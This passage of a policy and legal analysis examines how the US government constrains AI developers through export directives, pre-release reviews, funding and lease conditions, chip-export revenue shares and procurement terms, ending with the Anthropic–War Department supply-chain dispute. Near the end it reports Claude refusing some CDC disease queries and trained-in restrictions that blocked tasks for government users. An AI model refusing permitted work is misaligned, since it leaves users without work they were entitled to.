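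The government's case is weakest on access. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but doesn't see the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

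Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers use this technique, known as distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chatbot a deemed export when it does not make a program one.

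The cited grounds also have problems. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all non-US citizens except lawful permanent residents. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that fear. The power to impose interim controls applies to technologies identified through an interagency process. Kessler testified that the letter had no interagency review, so a challenger could ask whether that process had ever identified these models.

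No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department can therefore try the same method again.

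A later challenger would also be limited by the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to have a court strike down an arbitrary agency decision. The challenger could still argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that the official gave poor reasons.

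### When a request becomes coercion

The GPT-5.6 case raises a different legal problem, because the government issued no order. Officials may ask companies for favours, try to persuade them and criticise them in public, but they may not try to suppress constitutionally protected speech by threatening to use government power. Two Supreme Court cases show how judges distinguish persuasion from such threats.

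In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Court found that the practice was unconstitutional censorship because a distributor could not reasonably treat the notices as mere advice.

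In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court decided unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. As a guide, it considered how the official worded the communication, whether she had regulatory power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences.

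The answers to these questions are mixed for GPT-5.6. The officials had power, since the Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a model. OpenAI plainly disliked the request, and Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news". But the wording of the request is not public, and OpenAI described its participation as voluntary. Kessler came closest to mentioning consequences when he referred to "tools at our disposal", but he said this after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale, so it would matter more in a dispute over a later model.

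Even a clear threat might not break this rule, because the rule protects speech and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. A request to delay a model because it can break into computers also has little to do with the opinions it expresses. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials refused to allow a release unless the model stopped criticising the president. The Center for American Progress fears demands of that sort, and a secret process would make them hard to discover.

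The developer has the best claim, but it may lose contracts or official goodwill if it sues. Its customers can also sue, but they may struggle to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users because they could not show that federal pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 could at least cite OpenAI's statement that it had limited the preview at the government's request. A plaintiff who wins may still not receive compensation. After the Supreme Court revived the case against Vullo, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

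### What a sound review would specify

Courts are therefore a slow and uncertain remedy for a delay that may last two weeks, so most of the protection has to come from the terms of the review. The day counts below are illustrative.

The trigger for compulsory review should be a measured ability, described publicly but tested with secret questions. Officials could announce, for example, that review applies to any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help more often than the best model already on sale. The same approach would help with jailbreaks discovered after launch. Anthropic has proposed scoring them on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first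 measure. But if models are compared only with existing ones, a series of slightly more dangerous releases can add up to a large increase in danger. Reviewers should therefore also keep a fixed limit that does not move when a rival releases a more dangerous model.

A deadline has to cover the whole delay, including the trusted partners' head start. The government might have 30 days for its tests and the partners another 14. The developer could then release the model unless a named official had used a legal power to stop it. Officials who need more time would have to ask for it in writing. An emergency restriction imposed after launch could expire after 14 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The review should start again if the developer changes the model substantially, because otherwise it could sell a more capable version than the one it submitted.

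Officials who restrict a model should give their reasons when they announce the decision. In a page, they could state what the model did, why this is worse than what other models can do, and what change would end the restriction. They could share secret details with a few company employees who have security clearance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department publish similar guidance about the threat, the remedy and the likelihood that other models share the problem. It notes that private letters of this kind have often preceded public rules in the chip trade, so an emergency restriction on one company could lead to a general rule.

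An appeal should be heard by someone who did not make the original decision. The president could order a panel of officials from other agencies to hear a developer's appeal within five days, with technical staff who can repeat the disputed test. That would be quick, but the panel would still answer to the president. Only Congress can create a reliable right to go to court, and it could let judges examine classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress would go further and let Congress override a restriction. Legislators are unlikely to act in time to save a product launch, but they could end a restriction that had lasted for months.

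Officials should publish the framework and a running record of its use. For each model, the record could give the dates on which the review began and ended, the agencies that took part and any limits that the developer accepted. These details would not help an attacker, and over a year they would show whether reviews of one company's models regularly took six weeks while reviews of another's took one. Officials could delay the entry for an unannounced model until its launch to protect the developer's commercial plans.

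Smaller firms need practical help with reviews, even if the wording of the rules is identical for every firm. OpenAI could keep experts in Washington for the length of a review, but a company with 60 employees might have to stop other work to do the same. The government could accept remote access, pay for the computing that its own tests require and publish a practice version of the benchmark. It should also publish its criteria for trusted partners, so that a small security company that meets them could apply without depending on a developer to propose it. Open-weight developers need a way to enter the review before they publish their models.

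These terms would have changed the Fable dispute whichever side was right about the danger. If officials had restricted the model on 12 June and sent their evidence that evening, Anthropic could have submitted its comparison with weaker models by 15 June, and CAISI could have repeated it by 19 June. If the weaker models matched Fable, customers would have regained access after about a week. If not, the Commerce Department would have had a technical finding to show Congress and Anthropic's customers, and other developers would have known which ability to look for in their own models.

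The administration could adopt most of this immediately by publishing and amending its framework. It would need a statute to gain clear authority over remote access or to give developers access to the courts. Anthropic lost more from the June directive than any other developer, but it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

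## Attaching conditions to public money, land and export permission

When no statute requires a developer to accept tests or tighter security, officials can sometimes get it to agree by offering something it wants. A funding condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for public money, land, computing power or permission. Suppose the Energy Department leases a company a site with a power line, and in return the company agrees to let CAISI test every model it trains there. The department also needs a way to monitor the company, such as requiring a report on each training run, and a penalty, such as ending the lease if the company hides a run. When the benefit is money, the usual penalty is a clawback, in which the government takes back some or all of what it paid.

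The federal government also attaches conditions to money for states, usually to influence what their legislatures do. A company can challenge a condition by invoking its own constitutional rights, such as free speech, while a state can object that Congress did not give it clear notice of the condition or that it had no real choice but to accept.

### The CHIPS Act template

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. The recipients are chipmakers, but the awards show in unusual detail how to write conditions for a large technology company.

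The department pays in instalments as a company reaches milestones for construction, hiring and operation, according to NIST's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023). Recipients generally report at least twice a year. If a project misses its start or completion date, officials can recover up to the full award. Companies must also certify that their information is accurate, so a false report can lead to prosecution as well as recovery of the award.

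The limit on expansion in China has the harshest penalty. For ten years after receiving a grant, a company may not make a significant transaction that materially expands its chip manufacturing capacity in China or another "country of concern". If it does, the department must take back the whole award, as Orrick's *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022) explains.

Limits on share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, were harder to design. The Act forbids recipients to spend CHIPS money on buybacks or dividends. But a company could spend the grant on a factory it had already planned and use the money it saved to buy shares. The department therefore also sought limits on payments to shareholders from any source, generally for five years. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Approach to Applicant Capital Allocation Policies* (2024) lists exceptions the department might allow, including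 ordinary dividends, buybacks that offset share awards to staff, and payments after the company has met an investment target. Conditions on an AI grant could fail in the same way if they covered only the models that a developer trained with public money.

Companies that receive more than $150 million must also share unexpectedly high profits. The department set the terms project by project, but ITPro's *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government* quotes the general rule from the funding notice. The company pays a portion of its cash flow above an agreed threshold, up to a maximum of 75% of its award. As a formula:

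> Payment = the smaller of (share × amount above the threshold) and (75% × award)

Suppose a company that forecasts $4 billion in cash flow receives a $1 billion award. The two sides set the threshold 20% above the forecast, at $4.8 billion, and the government's share at 30%.

| Actual cash flow | Amount above the threshold | 30% of that amount | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | None | None | Nothing |
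| $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $360 million | $360 million |
| $8 billion | $3.2 billion | $960 million | $750 million (the maximum) |

The formula also discourages misleading forecasts. Officials try to pay no more than a project needs, so a company can seek a larger grant by forecasting low profits. But a low forecast also lowers the threshold. If this company had forecast $3 billion, the threshold would have been $3.6 billion, and it would have owed $720 million on an actual cash flow of $6 billion. A version for AI would be harder to run because the profit from one data centre is mixed up with the rest of a developer's business, whereas a factory can keep separate accounts.

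Profit sharing was controversial from the start. *US to require companies winning chipmaking subsidies to share excess profits* reported that Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, thought the requirement went beyond the authority Congress had granted. Democratic Senator Jack Reed replied that companies would lose nothing, since they would share profits only if they did exceedingly well.

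The Trump administration has since asked for more. It converted Intel's grants into shares in August 2025, and that November the Commerce Department offered new money for chip research but warned that it might expect equity stakes, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025). Applicants can decide not to apply, but a company that has already started building has much less choice when the government changes the terms, which is the hold-up problem. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that the government has often taken stakes in exchange for money originally meant to come without them.

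### Leasing federal land for data centres

Federal agencies own large sites, some next to laboratories or former nuclear plants that already have strong power connections. An agency can choose a site, invite proposals, and lease the land to a company that builds at its own expense. Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre, and companies mainly want electricity and quick environmental review.

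President Biden tried to attach safety duties to the use of federal land. Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each for frontier AI data centres. Developers would have to pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use. They would also have to follow security standards that covered protecting model weights, and work with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) on evaluating the models at the site.

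Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, on faster permits. The new order directs agencies to offer land, simplify environmental reviews and consider loans, grants or tax incentives for large projects. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order contains no general duty to protect model weights or submit models for evaluation.

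The next day the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Since July 2025, any duty concerning the models has had to come from the individual lease. A lease beside a nuclear laboratory will probably restrict who can enter the site, which protects the laboratory but does not show what a model can do. Two companies on neighbouring sites could also agree to quite different duties.

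The evaluation duty in Biden's version applied only to models connected with the federal site, so a developer could avoid evaluation of its most dangerous model by training it on private land and using the federal site for customer service. If the leaseholder is a property or energy company that rents its computers to a developer, the lease must require the company to pass the duties on to the developer.

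A stronger lease would cover the developer's most capable models wherever it trains them. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and safeguards) before they use an advanced model internally, and that they share important findings with the relevant agencies. The Energy Department could make both steps conditions of a lease. They would burden a developer much less than a year's delay in getting power, and the government would learn about models that might never go on sale.

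### A price for selling chips to China

Export permission is valuable because a company has no other legal way to make the sale. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chip was the H20, which it had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

The arrangement had almost no legal form. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that month that the government had published no regulation containing the requirement, Fortune (2025) reported. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reported that, according to an official at BIS, the export-control office, the licences did not mention the payment either. In December 2026 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees that the company had never paid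 the 15% on the relatively few H20s it shipped, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a new deal for the H200, a more powerful chip. This time the government would receive 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump then settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). By his account, the two men bargained over the rate as they would over a price, and it is hard to connect the result with any estimate of the security risk.

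The administration gave this payment a firmer legal basis. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, imposed a 25% import duty on certain chips. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China must first enter the United States for independent testing. The importer owes the duty when they arrive. Almost all chips that stay in the United States are exempt.

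For months the arrangement raised very little money. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The department eventually approved the sale of nearly 580,000 chips, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

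A 25% duty on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, although the customs value may differ from the sale price. In *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, Taylor (2026) found that customs statistics up to early November showed $955 million in duties assessed on this class of chips. He attributes between $600 million and $820 million of that to Nvidia's disclosed sales. Assessed duties are not always collected. Taylor is also a prominent critic of Trump. He found no public account from the White House, the Commerce Department or the Treasury of how much they had collected or where it went.

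The security conditions on these sales depended heavily on the companies involved. Teter said he helped negotiate the licence terms at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. He sent drafts to Chinese customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and passed their proposed changes to American officials. Officials often consult companies on whether a rule is workable. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to confirm that only authorised customers were using the chips, so there was little monitoring of compliance with this duty.

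### Can the government charge for an export licence?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 says "no fee may be charged" in connection with an export licence application. Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing* also points to a constitutional ban on taxing exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value, which the government had called a user fee.

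Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that both chip payments are illegal. The 15% share is easier to challenge, because Trump openly asked for it in exchange for licences and no statute authorised it. Its best defence under the constitutional ban on export taxes is that the H20 chips were shipped from Taiwan, since some courts have applied the ban only to goods shipped from the United States.

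The 25% duty is harder to challenge. The government can reply that the importer pays a tariff at customs, separately from the licence, under a law that lets the president adjust imports for national security. Dong answers that courts should look at how a charge works in practice. He argues that the chips enter the country only because the licence terms send them there, and that the duty falls almost entirely on chips that are about to leave. This is a good argument, but to accept it a court would have to look past the tariff's form and question a president's judgement about national security, which judges are often reluctant to do.

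Nvidia has little reason to bring the case, because it might lose the licences if it won. It did call the 15% demand a litigation risk in its filings, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*. Dong lists others who could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and AI developers whose Chinese competitors get better chips. Many of them also need favours from Washington. A state might be freer to sue, and could argue that the payments reduce the profits it taxes.

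### Using federal money against state AI laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI-related funding. That December, Trump signed an order attaching a condition to part of a $42 billion broadband programme, which pays mainly for internet connections in poorly served areas. The Commerce Department was to deny states with AI laws it considered too burdensome any money left over after they had paid for those connections, as far as federal law allowed. The order also told other agencies to consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to pass such a law, or not to enforce one while it received the money.

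The Senate had already rejected a similar condition in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that linked broadband money to a pause in state AI laws. The December order did not stop New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on frontier models little more than a week later. Legislators in other states may have weakened or dropped bills to protect their grants, but this would be difficult to detect from outside.

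The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the administration could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Transportation Department from requiring 20 states to help with immigration enforcement as a condition of transport money. A state that lost broadband money over an AI law could make the same argument, though neither case concerned AI.

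Even Congress faces limits when it attaches conditions to money for states. It must state a condition clearly before a state accepts the money, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the spending. It may put some financial pressure on states but may not compel them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, which typically made up more than a tenth of the state's budget.

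The threat to states' broadband funding is probably too small to count as compulsion. California's whole allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the state's annual spending. The stronger objections are that Congress created the programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and that rules for chatbots have little to do with laying cable in the countryside. The administration answers that conflicting state laws hold back the services that need fast networks, but that connection is rather distant. The small sum also makes the threat politically weak, because a large state can afford to lose the money and keep its law.

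### What a company can refuse

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could have withheld the benefit altogether. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide what the groups did with its money but could not make them profess a belief as a condition of receiving it.

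A lease that requires a developer to guard model weights or admit testers should therefore be legally safe, because it regulates conduct and serves the government's interest in security. A requirement to endorse the president's AI policy would almost certainly be struck down. Conditions on a model's public output are riskier than security conditions, since the company could argue that officials are using the land to influence speech the public did not fund.

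Developers can also refuse because they do not need the money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, more than three-quarters of the CHIPS Act budget for factories. If a $500 million grant came with a testing duty that might delay a major model by a month, a company with that much funding could decide the grant was not worth the delay. Smaller developers and universities would be more likely to accept, so grants would bind the organisations whose models worry officials least.

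The benefits with the strongest pull are the ones that investors cannot provide.

| Resource | Why a developer wants it from the government | Limit on its use as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Power and grid connections | New plants and lines take years to build | States and utilities control much of the process |
| Federal land | Some sites already have power lines and security | A developer can build on private land |
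| Permits | No private body can grant them | Agencies may demand only what the law allows |
| Export permission | There is no other legal route to the buyer | The ban on fees, and the buyer's own government |
| Classified warnings about attacks | No company can collect the same intelligence | Withholding them makes models easier to steal |

Federal officials will get the most from offering electricity and land if they agree on the developer's duties before construction and hand over the benefit in stages. Under a lease for a 600-megawatt site, for example, they could release 200 megawatts at a time. The developer would get the first 200 once an outside team had checked its protection of model weights, the next 200 when CAISI had access to its internal models, and the last 200 after a year of complete reports. The lease would state each condition from the start, along with a deadline for officials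 to respond and a right to arbitration. The developer could then borrow against the promised power, and officials would still have something to withhold two years into the project.

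## Buying AI: terms of use in government contracts

When a government buys AI, both sides can attach terms to the sale. An agency can ask for tests, a fixed version of a model and control over its own data. A developer can refuse to sell its model for certain purposes. In February 2026, one such refusal by Anthropic led President Trump to order every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

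### Three routes to a purchase

Ordinary procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. An agency normally publishes what it needs, compares offers and explains its choice. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Agencies that buy commercial software usually accept the seller's standard licence, unless a term conflicts with federal law or with their needs. A developer's usage rules can therefore become part of a government contract with little negotiation. The agency may not deal directly with the developer, because it often buys through a cloud company or defence contractor that has accepted those rules.

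An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of that rulebook. Congress lets the War Department use these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of the paperwork. The two sides can negotiate almost every term. If the department chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it can give that company a production contract without a second competition. This process is fast, but rivals have fewer chances to object and outsiders usually see less of the terms.

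The department used this route in June 2025 for a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, bringing the total to $800 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an agreement, so the total doesn't show what any company received. The department later cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's case history *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That leaves $600 million of the original ceilings, not counting the newer agreements for classified networks, which numbered eight by May 2026.

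The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, offers a third route. In August and September 2025 it announced deals at nominal prices: $1 per agency for a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT, $1 for Anthropic's Claude, 47 cents for Google's Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok. These prices save money at first and let staff try several products, but they make hold-up more likely. Suppose an agency with 20,000 staff pays $1 for the first year, and the normal price is $30 per person per month, or $7.2 million a year. If retraining staff and rebuilding tools for a rival product would cost $3 million, the first company could charge up to $10.2 million in the second year before switching became cheaper. An agency can avoid this by fixing the renewal price before anyone starts using the product.

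### The clauses that shape behaviour

A permitted-use clause defines what the agency may do with the model. The broadest version allows any lawful use. A developer's usage policy instead lists what customers may not do. If the contract refers to the policy "as amended", the developer can change the agency's rights unilaterally by updating the policy, so the agency should attach a dated copy to the contract and require the agency's consent to changes.

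Data clauses determine whether the developer may keep or learn from what government staff type into the model. In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training public models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Agencies also need the right to take their data and custom tools to another supplier.

Version changes matter more for AI than for most software because a new version can refuse tasks that the old one performed. The Anthropic litigation shows how an agency can control these changes. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The War Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A contract can make this practice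 a right by requiring that the old version stay available until the new one passes.

An audit clause has to cover both parties, because the agency wants to check the developer's security and the developer may want to know whether the agency is respecting the limits on use. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on military systems. A developer cannot expect to read classified prompts, but the contract could let an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) review the logs and report whether anyone broke the limits.

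Termination clauses determine how disruptive the end of a contract will be. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel a purchase for its own convenience, provided it pays for work already done. An agency that depends on a model also needs the developer to keep providing it while the agency moves to another supplier. Six months is a realistic minimum for classified work, because in the Anthropic case the department set a limit of 180 days and needed roughly that long.

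### Rules on "unbiased" models

One set of terms covers the content of a model's answers. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

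In guidance issued in December 2025, the budget office asks vendors mainly for documents: a usage policy, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the hidden instructions that steer a model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance is not binding for national security systems.

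A vendor can thus comply largely by disclosing how its model works. This is much easier than proving that the model is neutral, because there is no agreed test for neutrality. A model could carefully summarize the research on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment and still strike readers in both parties as biased. The weakness of these rules is that an official who dislikes a supplier could pressure it with a vague standard and the threat of charging it for removing its model. The government may choose what it buys, but it would be on much weaker legal ground if it demanded changes to the version that the public uses. A small developer that can afford only one version might make those changes anyway.

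### How Anthropic and the War Department fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the War Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a special usage policy. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

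The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

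Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

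At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the War Department had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth went much further, barring any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails.

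The formal designation came on 3 March, after the announcement. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the same day that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

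| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the bans and the designation while the case continues | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation but speed up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on almost every claim | |
| 25 September | | The judges rule 2–1 for the War Department |
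| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full court |

The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By then the department had nearly finished moving its classified AI work off Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of that work had moved, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan to move the rest.

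The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic remains excluded from War Department work under one statute, while Lin's ruling against the designation under the other statute and against the wider bans remains in force.

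The exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth's post described. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the statute at issue there still allowed contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing software for the department's systems. Many companies may drop Claude anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

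### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company has published only parts of the contract. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, within limits on the same two subjects. The models may not direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and the department may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. Within days, after public criticism, the two sides added that the surveillance limit covers tracking people with data bought from commercial companies, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

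Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ most on weapons. Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even where it was legal, whereas OpenAI's limit depends on existing rules. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, which would be valuable protection, but outsiders cannot confirm this from excerpts. OpenAI's revised surveillance terms are much closer to Anthropic's position than the phrase "all lawful purposes" suggests.

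OpenAI also kept some technical control. It provides the models through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the California court quotes from press reports, but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the business. Filters that can stop a forbidden request might protect better than Anthropic's policy, which relied entirely on the customer's promise to comply. How well they work depends on whether OpenAI can change them without the department's consent, which the published excerpts don't make clear.

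### The law behind a supply-chain risk designation

Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The usual example is a foreign supplier that hides a way for spies to get in.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The head of the War Department | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
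| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Main steps | Consult officials, make a written finding, notify Congress | Make a written finding; notify the supplier and hear its response first, unless the need is urgent |
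| Where a supplier can challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either statute, the official must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

A court first asks whether the supplier's conduct fits the definition. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Section 4713 is broader, and the D.C. Circuit's majority read it broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, so the supplier's motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic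 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the law's history points to a narrower purpose than the majority's dictionary definitions suggest.

Henderson's reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, since most of them describe hostile acts. The majority's reading would also cover OpenAI, because a company that runs its own safety filters can control what the model does for the department, whatever its motives.

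The second issue is the evidence for Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence for this, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied more on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority feared that Anthropic might build in further refusals that the department would discover only when it needed the model.

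That risk is real, but the record suggests it was manageable. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's requests about disease, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate (Fortune, 2026). If so, the department cannot rule out hidden refusals in any company's model. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind.

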